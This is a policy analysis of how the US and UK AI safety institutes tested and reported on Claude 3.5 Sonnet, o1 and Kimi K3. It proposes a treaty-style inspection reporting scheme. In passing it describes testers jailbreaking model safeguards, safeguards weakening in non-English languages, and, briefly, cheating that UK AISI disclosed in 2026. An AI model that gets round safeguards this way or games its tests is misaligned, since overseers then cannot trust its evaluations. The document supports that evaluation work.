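Anthropic and OpenAI learned the institutes' first results before releasing their models. The accounts published after the releases described US AISI's tests fairly fully and UK AISI's in less detail.

### How the findings reached the public

The institutes do not say how many days each company had to consider the initial findings, or whether the companies changed anything in response. UK AISI set out its terms for such feedback in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024). It did not guarantee that its feedback was accurate, and it took no responsibility for a company's later release decisions.

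The public reports came out 28 days after the release of Sonnet and 13 days after the release of o1. UK AISI and NIST announced each report on the same day, and both institutes' sites carried the same summary, so readers in the two countries had a single official account.

During the 28 days, the public had to rely largely on Anthropic to learn how safe the new Sonnet was. The company's *Model Card Addendum* mentioned the joint test without giving a result, but it did report Anthropic's own tests. The new Sonnet correctly refused 89.2% of the toxic requests in one collection, down from 96.4% for the older model, and wrongly refused fewer harmless ones. Anthropic's staff also judged its overall rate of harmful answers to be slightly better than the older model's. The public did not learn until November that both institutes had got past the safeguards on most of the harmful requests they tried.

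OpenAI's system card for o1 was just as brief. OpenAI wrote that the institutes' evaluations were "not included in this report". It also disclosed that it had run its own tests for severe risks on a near-final version, then made the model better at following instructions and formats before the release. The institutes had reported faults in tool use and formatting, so they may have received the near-final version or an earlier one. OpenAI did not say which version it had given them.

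The institutes could probably have published something sooner. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* estimates that automated testing, the lightest level, takes one to two weeks including quality checks and reporting. The next level adds work by experts, and the tests alone take one to two weeks. The 2024 exercises included some expert work, so a full report by release day would have required earlier access or a later release. But the institutes had already written or presented something to each company, and they could have drawn on that for a short public statement. Part of the o1 report also seems to predate the release, since the institutes refer to protective measures that "will be implemented" in the public version.

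There was a case for delaying publication, because it gives a company time to repair its safeguards before attackers learn that they are weak, and testers time to check their figures. Neither benefit requires an open-ended delay, but the institutes had not promised the public a date.

Even so, publishing the reports improved on earlier practice. The post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* could discuss only a few lines in Anthropic's model card about UK AISI's test of the first version of that model. MLex described the November report as the first time the two institutes had shared results from parallel testing of a model.

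NIST marks its Sonnet summary as updated on 20 March 2025 and its o1 summary as updated on 4 February 2025, but lists no changes on either page. This hardly matters for a research summary, but an inspection body would have to keep every version and explain each correction, because a dispute could depend on a single altered figure.

### Findings and names left out

The institutes left whole findings and names out of the reports rather than covering parts of the text with black bars. A black bar shows where something is missing and roughly how long it was, but readers may not notice an omission unless the institutes mention it.

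| What the institutes withheld | What they published instead |
|---|---|
| UK AISI's biology findings on both models | A statement that it was not publishing them "at this time" |
| Names and wording of the jailbreaks | Code names, with a note on where most of the attacks came from |
| Full descriptions of UK AISI's 47 hacking tasks | A table of six examples, and short remarks on some others |
| UK AISI's private queries about crime and self-harm | The number of queries on each subject |
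| UK AISI's hacking results task by task | Averages by skill and difficulty, with a few tasks named |
| Conclusions of the experts who read o1's hacking attempts | The experts' agencies and the subjects they considered |

The biology findings are the most serious omission. UK AISI did not explain why it left them out or describe the tests it had run. Its general policy was to publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national-security information. *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* explains that UK AISI could not release everything because the results often contained sensitive material. This reason is plausible for biology, where a detailed account of what a model got right could help someone choose it for a dangerous project.

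UK AISI also withheld its overall conclusion. NIST reported that o1 was generally comparable to the best reference models on US AISI's biology questions. Readers cannot tell whether UK AISI agreed, or whether it had found a danger that those questions missed.

UK AISI could have added one sentence stating that its results gave no reason to change the American conclusion, without revealing any test questions. But if it published such a reassurance whenever it was true, attackers would learn from its silence about a future model that this was the one to try. A multinational body could avoid this by deciding what it would publish about every model before it knew any of the results.

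It is also unclear how many attacks the institutes tried, because they used separate code names for the jailbreaks. US AISI and UK AISI connected only one pair of names, and each used public attacks that the other may also have tried. Based on their descriptions, the total could be between five and seven. NIST's summary also describes US AISI's jailbreaks as publicly available, although one was a private attack based on a public technique.

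UK AISI kept most of its hacking tasks secret, so outsiders have to trust its judgement of how hard the tasks were. They also can't repeat some of its work on safeguards. AgentHarm, the set of harmful agent tasks, is public, but UK AISI used a version with somewhat different categories and some unpublished questions. It also used 46 of the 115 queries in its private collection on crime. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, had suggested some of the queries and reworded others.

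US AISI could publish more because it mostly used public tests. It published five models' success rates on each of the 40 Cybench challenges, so anyone can compare o1 with Sonnet challenge by challenge. It also published the full instructions for its grader. UK AISI did neither for its own tests. Inspectors who want outsiders to check a finding would therefore need to include some public tests in every inspection, even if the private ones are better.

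US AISI held back some expert judgement. Specialists, some from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, read the models' hacking attempts and considered how the models' abilities might carry over to real attacks. The o1 report has no section on their conclusions, which may have been classified or may have influenced the text without acknowledgement.

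Nobody signed either report, and the title pages carry only the institutes' names. This practice is common in government research and protects junior staff from pressure. In a disputed inspection, however, governments would want to know who vouched for each finding and whether the whole team agreed.

### A disclaimer in place of a verdict

Both reports open with a disclaimer in which US AISI and UK AISI warn readers not to take the results as an indication of whether a model was safe or appropriate for release. They call the findings a partial assessment at one point in time, and add that judging the size and likelihood of the risks would require information they had not gathered. They also write that their comparison of models "cannot provide a reliable comparison of capabilities", which is surprising because the reports consist mainly of such comparisons. They were probably trying to avoid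 appearing to rank commercial products, since the next lines rule out any endorsement.

The main part of the disclaimer was justified. The institutes had tested a few abilities in a short time and had no agreed limit to judge them against. Without the disclaimer, a company could have advertised its model as approved by two governments. In October 2024, UK AISI considered the science too young for certification. The disclaimer also protected the institutes from blame if one of the models later caused harm.

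Readers nevertheless had to interpret the scores themselves, with less information than the testers had. UK AISI said its evaluations gave governments a basis for deciding whether and how to intervene, so officials presumably formed a judgement, but the public could not see it.

The institutes could reach a firm conclusion when the question was narrow enough. UK AISI found that Sonnet's safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person. This finding covered only one part of the system, so UK AISI did not have to decide whether the whole model was safe.

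UK AISI planned to reach more conclusions of this sort by defining thresholds, or levels of ability that would signal a severe risk, and specifying in advance which test results would count as crossing them. Testers could then report, as treaty inspectors would need to, that a model is above a threshold without claiming that every model below it is safe.

The position of the disclaimer was a weakness too. The full warning is in the technical reports, while NIST's shorter summaries only call the findings preliminary and mention some of the limits. People who read only the summaries were the most likely to mistake a reassuring score for approval, and they missed the clearest warning against doing so.

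### Publication in 2025 and 2026

UK AISI has since published more about general trends and about problems in its own work. The UK government announced the *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025 in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In the announcement, Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, called the report the most robust public evidence from any government body on the speed of AI progress. The report pooled results from many models, which lets an institute describe a danger without publicly grading each company's product. According to the announcement, no model in the institute's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour.

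That reassurance was soon out of date, given the cheating and the unauthorised attacks that UK AISI disclosed in 2026. An institute that publishes its own failures gives outsiders some reason to trust its other findings. Inspectors should have a duty to publish theirs, because a faulty or dangerous test could harm the host and make the result less credible.

In mid-2026, UK AISI and CAISI published a preliminary joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that it was less capable at hacking than the leading closed American models.

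CAISI had become less reluctant to pass judgement, at least on foreign models. In September 2025, NIST published its evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with the words "shortcomings and risks" in the headline. Howard Lutnick, the US Secretary of Commerce, used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The measurements may be sound, but a government that praises its own industry in the same announcement gives the other side an easy reason to dismiss them. A multinational body would have to publish its findings without a minister's commentary, and in the same form for every country's models.

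The public could still easily miss a developer's refusal to allow testing. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report, based on unnamed people familiar with the matter, that Anthropic had declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. When an institute publishes only some of its results and says nothing about a model, it may have found something sensitive, may still be writing, or may never have had access. A public list of models inspected, models awaiting inspection and models whose developers refused access would remove that ambiguity.

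### How nuclear inspectors report

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes conclusions about states while keeping most of the evidence confidential. Its inspectors check whether states are diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses, and its model safeguards agreement of the early 1970s sets the basic rules. The agency may not publish what it learns from inspections or pass it to other states, with two exceptions. It may give its 35-state Board of Governors the specific information needed to deal with a case, and it may publish summarised information about a state's nuclear material if the board decides to and the states concerned agree.

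The inspected state receives more. The agency has to tell it the results of inspections and the conclusions drawn from them, including a statement for each area in which the state accounts for its nuclear material.

Once a year, the agency also reports to the board on all its safeguards work. The detailed report is restricted, but the public can read a short statement of the conclusions, whose wording depends on how much the inspectors were able to check:

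- In states that have accepted the agency's wider inspection powers, and where it has finished the necessary evaluation, it can conclude that **all** nuclear material remained in peaceful activities.
- In other states with comprehensive agreements, it can conclude only that **declared** nuclear material remained in peaceful activities.
- In the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, the conclusion covers only the material under safeguards in selected facilities.

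AI inspectors could copy this practice. A team that had tested only the model a company submitted would limit its conclusion to submitted models. A team that had also checked the company's servers for other models could draw a broader conclusion. Readers could then tell from the wording what the inspectors had been able to check.

The IAEA can reach conclusions partly because it has defined amounts to look for. For example, it treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. In 2024, the US and UK institutes had no equivalent threshold for hacking or biology.

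The system depends heavily on trust in the agency because outsiders cannot examine the evidence behind its ordinary conclusions. In contested cases, such as Iran's, the director general sends the board a separate, much more detailed report. The board often agrees to release it, but journalists tend to obtain it first. An AI inspectorate should expect its most controversial reports to leak too, and should keep details that could help an attacker in a separate document.

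If the board finds that a state has broken its agreement, it reports this to the agency's members and to the United Nations Security Council and General Assembly.

### How chemical weapons inspectors report

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has stricter deadlines and gives the inspected state a formal right to comment. The Verification Annex of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out the steps for an ordinary inspection:

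1. Within 24 hours of finishing, the team meets the host and hands over its preliminary findings in writing. The head of the team signs them. The host countersigns to confirm that it has seen them, which does not mean that it agrees.
2. Within 10 days, the inspectors write a factual final report, which also covers how well the host cooperated. Inspectors who saw things differently may attach their own observations.
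3. The host receives the report immediately and can add written comments.
4. Within 30 days of the inspection, the report and the comments go to the organisation's director-general.
5. If something remains unclear, the director-general asks the state to explain. If the facts suggest a breach, or the doubts remain, the director-general informs the Executive Council, which represents the member states.

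The final report stays confidential. The organisation may publish general information about how the convention is working, but it normally needs a state's consent to release information about that state.

After a challenge inspection, the inspectors have 72 hours from returning to their office to write a preliminary report, which goes to the accusing state, the host and the Executive Council. The host sees a draft of the final report within 20 days and can ask the organisation not to circulate confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons. The staff should accept the host's proposed changes where possible, but they have the final say. The final report is due within 30 days, with the detailed evidence in an appendix that stays with the organisation.

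The institutes showed the companies their initial findings, which is something like the first step of a right of reply, but they did not publish a reply from either company. A reply from OpenAI might have cleared up some of the questions about o1, because the company could have stated which version it had supplied and whether it had since fixed the faults in tool use.

A dispute over Syria shows why the rule on differing observations matters more than it may seem. In March 2019, an OPCW fact-finding team reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon in Douma. Two months later, an internal assessment leaked in which one of the organisation's inspectors argued that someone had probably placed the gas cylinders by hand rather than dropping them from an aircraft. Russia and Syria treated the leak as proof that the organisation had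 suppressed dissent. The OPCW replied that the inspector had not belonged to the fact-finding team and had worked with incomplete information. That reply might have been more convincing if the OPCW had published it, along with his objection, in the original report.

### A reporting scheme for AI inspections

A multinational body could combine the IAEA's public conclusions with the OPCW's deadlines and right of reply. No AI agreement does this, so the scheme below is an inference from those two systems and from the gaps in the 2024 reports. The number of days is only a starting point for negotiation.

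| Deadline after the last test | Who receives it | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | The host | Signed preliminary findings, with counts as well as percentages |
| 10 days | The host | Draft report |
| 17 days | The inspection body | The host's corrections, its reply and its requests to protect secrets |
| 21 days | All parties to the agreement | Final report, the reply and any separate findings |
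| 21 days | The public | Common finding, the reply and a list of what is in the restricted annex |

**The common public finding** would answer the question in the agreement in one of three ways: the model exceeded the limit, the inspectors found no indication that it did, or they could not tell. The last answer would suit a model with faults like the early o1's. The finding would also include the version tested and the test's main limitations, so readers would not have to look for them in a longer document.

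**The restricted annex** would hold the private tasks, the jailbreaks and the full logs. Specialists from every party could read it at the body's headquarters but could not take copies. The public would see a list of its contents, with a reason for withholding each item and a date for reviewing the decision. Results and test questions would need different review dates, because a finding about an old model becomes much less sensitive once better models are freely available, while the questions remain sensitive for as long as inspectors use them. Under such a rule, UK AISI would have had to reconsider withholding its 2024 biology findings by now, even if it kept the questions secret.

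If each team signed its own findings, the teams could disagree openly. Suppose an agreement banned models that could solve more than half of 40 named hacking challenges, and a model submitted the right answer to 21. One team counts all 21 and finds a breach. The other reads the logs and decides that the model copied two of the answers from a website, which leaves 19 and no breach. Averaging the two counts would give 20, which is within the limit, and would hide the dispute. The teams should instead report publicly that the outcome depends on those two challenges, and each should sign its own explanation. Other states' specialists could then read the logs of those attempts.

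The right of reply would let the host correct mistakes, explain its side and ask for the removal of unrelated secrets. The host could not block the finding. Some of Anthropic's outside evaluators need the company's permission to publish, which may be acceptable in a private contract but would defeat the purpose of an inspection.

The deadlines would be the hardest part to negotiate. If testing took two weeks and reporting three, a company would have to submit its final model 35 days before release for the public finding to appear in time. That would have meant 17 September 2024 for Sonnet and 31 October for o1. Companies would see this as a costly delay. The parties could instead let the release go ahead and publish a short interim finding the same day, but they would then have to decide what to do if the final report showed a breach after millions of people had begun using the model.

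States may also object to the annex because specialists who read a successful jailbreak or a biology transcript could remember enough to use it. A government might send specialists for that purpose. The body could keep the most dangerous items from all national specialists and let only a few of its own staff read them. The parties would then have to rely on those staff members' account of part of the evidence, as states already do with the IAEA.

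The public finding would still need a disclaimer, but the disclaimer could be narrower than the one from 2024. It would state that the finding covers only the limits in the agreement, and that a model within those limits may be dangerous in other ways.

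## Joint tests after 2024 and with more governments

The two institutes published their next joint assessment of a model 19 months after the o1 report. By then, both belonged to an international network whose members had tried parts of the same procedure in larger groups.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI tested only the model's hacking abilities and reported their findings on 23 July in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

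One test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 real weaknesses in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each weakness into a working attack. Milestones include crashing the program and reading and changing its memory, and the last is running any code the attacker chooses.

The other test, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 computers. An attack takes 32 steps, and the institutes estimated that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. They gave Kimi K3 ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

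Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, which had been the best at hacking among open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download). It did much worse than the leading American models. The table also includes two details from press accounts: the American average on ExploitBench, from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, and GLM-5.2's result on the last milestone, from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

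| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% on average |
| Weaknesses taken to the last milestone | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | Not given | 7 and 6 for the best two |

The comparison in the last row depends heavily on the choice of measure. Kimi K3 would tie with the best American models on The Last Ones by Pass@10, the measure both institutes used for hacking in 2024, because each model completed the attack at least once. But its share of successful attempts was far lower. Ten attempts are also too few for a precise estimate, since a single success is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to over 40%.

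The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone gave it initial access. They cautioned that The Last Ones has no active defenders, does not penalize setting off alarms and was deliberately built with a way through.

This time, the institutes attributed everything to "UK AISI / CAISI" and did not say which of them ran each test. Each may have contributed one of the two tests, since UK AISI has built attack simulations of this kind and the charts are credited to CAISI. Readers got a single account, which the 2024 reports had not given them, but they could no longer trace each finding to one team.

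The institutes also published much faster, seven days after the model's release. They produced a web page with charts instead of a long technical report, and did not name the American models used for comparison. Moonshot could not check whether the comparison was fair without knowing which models had outperformed its own. NIST updated the page on 12 August without listing the changes.

### Testing without the developer's help

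NIST does not mention any role for Moonshot, such as an agreement, early access or a chance to comment. The institutes probably did not need any of these, since Kimi K3 had been publicly available for a week.

The institutes ran only a selection of their hacking tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3’s hosting setup", which they did not explain. They may have wanted to keep their private tests secret. Until Moonshot published the weights, the model presumably ran on servers that the institutes did not control, and whoever runs a server can read the prompts sent to it. Slow or unreliable service is another possible explanation. Kimi K3's place on the institutes' combined scale of hacking ability is based on ExploitBench alone, so its margin of error is wider than the other models'.

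The institutes tested the American models with some of their safeguards switched off, which probably required the developers' cooperation. They had to test Kimi K3 with its safeguards in place, but this made little difference because the safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. If it had refused, the institutes would have had no helpful-only version they could use to measure what it could do.

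A developer that does not want a test could also interfere by closing the testers' accounts, or by recognising the testers and giving them a weaker model.

Publishing the weights removes most of these obstacles. Inspectors can then run their own copy, record its fingerprint and use their private tests without anyone watching. UK AISI had planned to test Kimi K3 this way once the weights were out. Moonshot later released them under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. But by then other people could also have copies, which no government could recall. If a treaty banned the release of models above some limit, a test done after release could prove a breach but not prevent it.

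The joint assessment took place within the 11 days between the model's release and the planned publication of its weights. That is enough time for a warning if the developer announces its plans. Inspectors would have no such window for a closed model that a state keeps for its own use.

### Mostly separate work

UK AISI's publications list includes no other joint model assessment with the American institute between the o1 report and October 2026, though the two may have done unpublished joint work. They did write a paper together on analysing logs, which the network cites in its guidance.

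Otherwise, the two institutes mostly published on different models. UK AISI reported alone on Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and on two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. NIST published CAISI's own evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, which compared it with DeepSeek V3.1, a model CAISI had also tested. GLM-5.2 is the closest to an overlap, because UK AISI tested it alone and both institutes then compared Kimi K3 with it.

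This division saves effort, but it gives outsiders little chance to see whether the two institutes would reach the same result on the same model.

In May 2026, UK AISI agreed with its Australian counterpart to collaborate on evaluation practice and share research findings. In June, the UK issued a joint statement with Germany on AI safety and security.

### Three exercises in a network of ten

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They have published three joint testing exercises. The first, the pilot on Llama 3.1 405B, tested the model's general academic knowledge, its tendency to invent answers and its performance in several languages.

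*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on the second exercise, which tested whether safeguards hold in different languages. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers the third, on agents. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) compares the members' roles in all three.

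| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leaders** | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore | Singapore for fraud and data leaks, UK for hacking |
| **Other named participants** | None | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, UK | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea |
| **Models** | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Two unnamed models for each subject |
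| **Tasks** | Knowledge, invented answers, languages | 699 prompts on five kinds of harm | 156 on fraud and leaks, 119 on hacking |
| **Languages** | Several, including Swahili and Yoruba | Ten | Nine for fraud and leaks |
| **Who ran the models** | The leaders | Singapore, with separate runs by Australia and Japan | Singapore, France and South Korea for fraud and leaks; UK, EU and Australia for hacking |

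The second exercise also had a hacking part, which the table leaves out. Adan and colleagues count the United States as a participant in that exercise but not in the third. The teams in the third still used CAISI's version of Cybench, because CAISI had published the code.

The members were studying testing methods, so they chose models that were easy to obtain and did not try to rank them. No company had to give them access to a model before its release. The exercises are therefore good evidence of how multiple teams can work together, but almost no evidence of how those teams could gain access to an unreleased model.

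With more people involved, small errors in the record also became harder to catch. Vij and colleagues describe both models in the second exercise as having 20 to 30 billion parameters. That fits Gemma 2, which has 27 billion, but the open versions of Mistral Large at the time had 123 billion, so either the size or the name is wrong. For the third exercise, Seah and colleagues give a total of 156 tasks, but the sets on fraud and leaks add up to 158.

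### Translating prompts and code

For the second exercise, the members translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili and Telugu. They combined human and machine translation and had native speakers check the results. The prompts covered violent crime, other crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's instructions.

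Safeguards in the other languages were generally a little weaker than in English, by no more than about 10 to 15 percentage points. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, the models sometimes opened with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway. An English-speaking team would miss these failures, but a user who speaks the language could easily find them.

But Vij and colleagues could not be sure that every prompt was equally difficult in every language. Some translations mixed languages because they kept English names, and some prompts mentioned Japanese media figures whom a model might handle differently in French. They recommended adapting prompts to each culture. Adapted prompts are more natural but less like the originals, which makes differences between languages harder to interpret.

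Testing agents was harder because the members also had to translate the agents' tools. The third exercise used 132 simulated tools, such as programs for sending messages or searching files, and the members produced about 1,000 translated versions of them across eight languages. They had to decide which words in the code to translate, because programmers in many countries keep command names in English and translating everything would have been unrealistic.

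Seah and colleagues report that mismatches between tasks and tools sometimes caused failures, and that the teams could not test every translated function. Suppose a task tells an agent to send a bill to "Mary", and the translator changes the name to "Maria" but leaves "Mary" in the simulated address book. The agent looks for Maria, finds nobody and gives up.

Such a failure could even count against the model's safety, because the testers marked an inability to use the tools as a fail in harmless tasks with missing details or hidden risks. So one model's average pass rate of only 23% did not mean that it behaved dangerously in the other 77% of the tasks. In English, where translation could not be the cause, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks.

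A treaty score should keep the two kinds of failure separate. A multinational team could also base its official score on one language and use the others to look for weaknesses. Native speakers from at least two states would then confirm any weaknesses found.

### Agreeing on what counts as harm

In both exercises, a language model graded the answers and people checked its grades. For the second, Singapore wrote a marking guide, and each institute marked answers in one to three languages. Staff still had to settle borderline cases as they went, and they added a category for answers that nobody could sensibly mark as acceptable or unacceptable.

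The third exercise had two graders. Depending on the language, one disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of the tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The graders were usually more lenient than people. For instance, when an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, people failed it because it had partly complied, but some graders passed it because it had not finished the task.

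In Mandarin, both graders were stricter than the human markers. The graders may have judged Mandarin differently from other languages, or the people marking Mandarin may have been more lenient than those marking other languages. Because different people marked each language, we cannot tell from the published rates which explanation is right.

The human markers also disagreed with each other. For example, they were unsure whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. In the second exercise, some changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. Most languages had only a few markers, so one strict marker could have lowered a whole language's score.

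The exercises suggest a partial remedy. In the third, Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's marking of the English tasks. A multinational team could go further by having all its members mark the same 50 English transcripts before turning to their own languages. This would show how strictly each member marks, and the team could discuss the differences before any government had a stake in the answer. The team should also keep the graders' verdicts off the main marking sheet, as Singapore did, so that they don't influence the people marking.

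France found a fault in the grader's instructions that was unrelated to language. The instructions required the grader to work out whether a task was malicious or harmless before judging the agent's behaviour, although the testers already knew which it was. France wrote a version without this step and tried it with another model. An extra team that examines the method may be more useful than one that only adds more scores.

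### Common software and common settings

The network used two software frameworks. Singapore ran its tests on Moonshot, its own open-source toolkit, which is unrelated to the similarly named company that made Kimi K3. The hacking teams used UK AISI's Inspect. Each group shared software internally, but nobody could simply move a test from one framework to the other.

The hacking work came closest to the repetition that was missing in 2024. UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia used the same two sets of challenges, 40 from Cybench and 79 from a collection called Intercode. They first agreed on standard settings, with ten attempts per challenge and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and ran these to check that their set-ups were consistent. Then they divided up the settings to vary:

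- **Tools.** Removing one of the agent's tools made no significant difference, probably because the others could do much the same work.
- **Instructions.** Adding advice on how to reason made no significant difference either.
- **Randomness.** One model did worse when the testers made its choice of words more random, but the other did not. The testers had left other settings different between the two models, which may explain it.
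- **Token limit.** One model used up its allowance in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, yet doubling the allowance hardly helped.
- **Number of attempts.** Uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

These results are reassuring, since small differences between teams' agents might not matter much. But such results go out of date quickly. In 2026, UK AISI found that larger computing allowances do reveal more ability, which suggests that newer models can use tokens that older ones wasted. The parties to an agreement would have to review its standard settings regularly.

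The exercise also shows a difficulty with having one team repeat a sample of another's tests. This works best when a model performs consistently on each challenge, as o1 mostly did on Cybench. On Intercode, one model had mixed results on 39 of the 79 challenges and the other on 45. If a model has a one-in-ten chance of solving a challenge on each attempt, two honest teams with ten attempts each will disagree about 45% of the time on whether the model can solve it. The second team should therefore compare numbers of successes as well as passes and fails.

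Teams may also disagree because they access a model through different services. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), the guidance discussed earlier, warns that the same model may have materially different abilities when run by different providers, for example because one has compressed it. In the second exercise, Japan and Australia repeated tests in Japanese and Mandarin with slightly different hosting to look for such effects. A multinational team could avoid most of the problem by using a single host, but it would then depend on that host.

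### Who gets to run the models

Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, on subjects such as phishing and impersonation, and helped analyse the hacking results. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks and scored them by its own method. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three exercises.

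Canada is rich, so money cannot be the whole explanation. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the records do not show whether either country wanted a different role. They also define independence partly as the ability to run and repeat tests, so they were bound to find that institutes without this ability were less independent. They are still right that a state that only supplies tasks and marks answers has to trust another state's account of what the model did.

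The cost of closing this gap depends on the model. Ten attempts at each of 40 Cybench challenges, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, use at most 1 billion tokens, as do ten attempts at The Last Ones. At an illustrative price of 5 dollars per million tokens, either test would cost at most 5,000 dollars, which almost any government could afford. Running a very large open-weight model privately is much more expensive, because it requires specialised servers and people to maintain them.

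Hardware alone would not be enough. One African project that Adan and colleagues examined, a study of fetal ultrasound scans, ran on a single consumer graphics card. Hospitals in five African countries supplied the scans, but researchers elsewhere designed the study and analysed the results.

Adan and colleagues recommend giving every participant direct access to the models and the lead on at least one part of the work. Letting every state lead part of an inspection would slow it down and could put an inexperienced team in charge of a difficult test. A shared testing centre would be a cheaper compromise. The inspection body would own the computers, and any member could ask to rerun a test there with its own staff supervising.

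### From joint exercises to written guidance

The members met in San Diego in December 2025 and renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and announced that the UK would coordinate the network. The new name dropped the word "safety", as the British and American institutes' names had earlier that year. It also describes a narrower task, since governments can agree on how to measure a model without agreeing on whether anyone should restrict it.

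Adan and colleagues found no published joint exercise after July 2025. The network turned to written guidance, beginning with UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026. The members agreed on eight principles, including that evaluators should set clear objectives, make their work repeatable in principle, state their uncertainty and consider different languages and cultures. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* described the same outcome more narrowly than the British document did, as agreement on "automated" evaluations.

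They left five questions open:

- whether evaluators need a theory of how the ability they measure could lead to real harm;
- what to do first when time and money are short;
- what to publish and what to keep secret;
- how flexible a standard report should be;
- how to test a whole AI system, including the software around the model.

According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network met again in Seoul in July 2026, having just completed its first guidance document, on automated tests. Individual members had written papers on three of the open questions. France's national institute advised evaluators to establish first which decision their work would inform and what result would change that decision, and to begin with light tests. Canada's institute argued for as much transparency as possible about methods, while withholding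 dangerous details such as successful jailbreaks. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* called for tests that reflect how people actually use a system.

These papers are members' proposals, so the other governments have not committed to them. The two remaining questions are important for inspections because states would struggle to agree on which abilities to limit without a shared theory of harm, and to compare findings about different countries' models without a standard report. The first document does not cover interpretation, so two governments could follow it exactly, get the same score and still disagree about whether the model was too dangerous to release. The members plan to work on further guidance, particularly for agents.

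## Staff, legal status and duties of a multinational team

Engineers, scientists and subject specialists from both institutes carried out the 2024 tests, with help from other parts of government and from private organisations. Neither report gives the size of the teams or the hours they worked, so a government that wanted to repeat the tests would know roughly what the staff did but would have to guess how many people it needed.

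### Who did the work in 2024

US AISI and UK AISI usually call the people who ran the tests "staff", but the work shows what kinds of expertise they had. Engineers built the virtual computers and repaired the agents. Security specialists judged how difficult UK AISI's hacking tasks were, and others checked the results by hand for faults.

Both institutes also used outside experts. The National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency supplied reviewers for the hacking tests, the Home Office advised on harmful requests, and METR and Gray Swan AI contributed tasks. Counting the institutes, at least five parts of the two governments contributed to tests that the public knew as the work of the institutes alone.

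Reading an agent's attempts takes a lot of expert time. o1 made 400 attempts on Cybench alone. An expert who spent 15 minutes on each would need 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks, to read them all. Including the four reference models would raise the total to 500 hours. US AISI and UK AISI do not say how many attempts the experts read, but they probably read only a selection.

The institutes also planned longer tests of the new Sonnet after its release. If a permanent inspectorate did this for every model, its staff would soon be working on several generations at once.

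### Budgets, pay and conflicts of interest

In June 2023, the British department that would house UK AISI had one AI researcher. Less than a year later, the institute had more than 30 technical researchers, by its own account. By mid-2026, it had more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to public supercomputers. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a reprinted New York Times article, puts the whole workforce at roughly 100, so one of the figures may be out of date or based on a different way of counting staff. In October 2026, the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That sum may cover several years.

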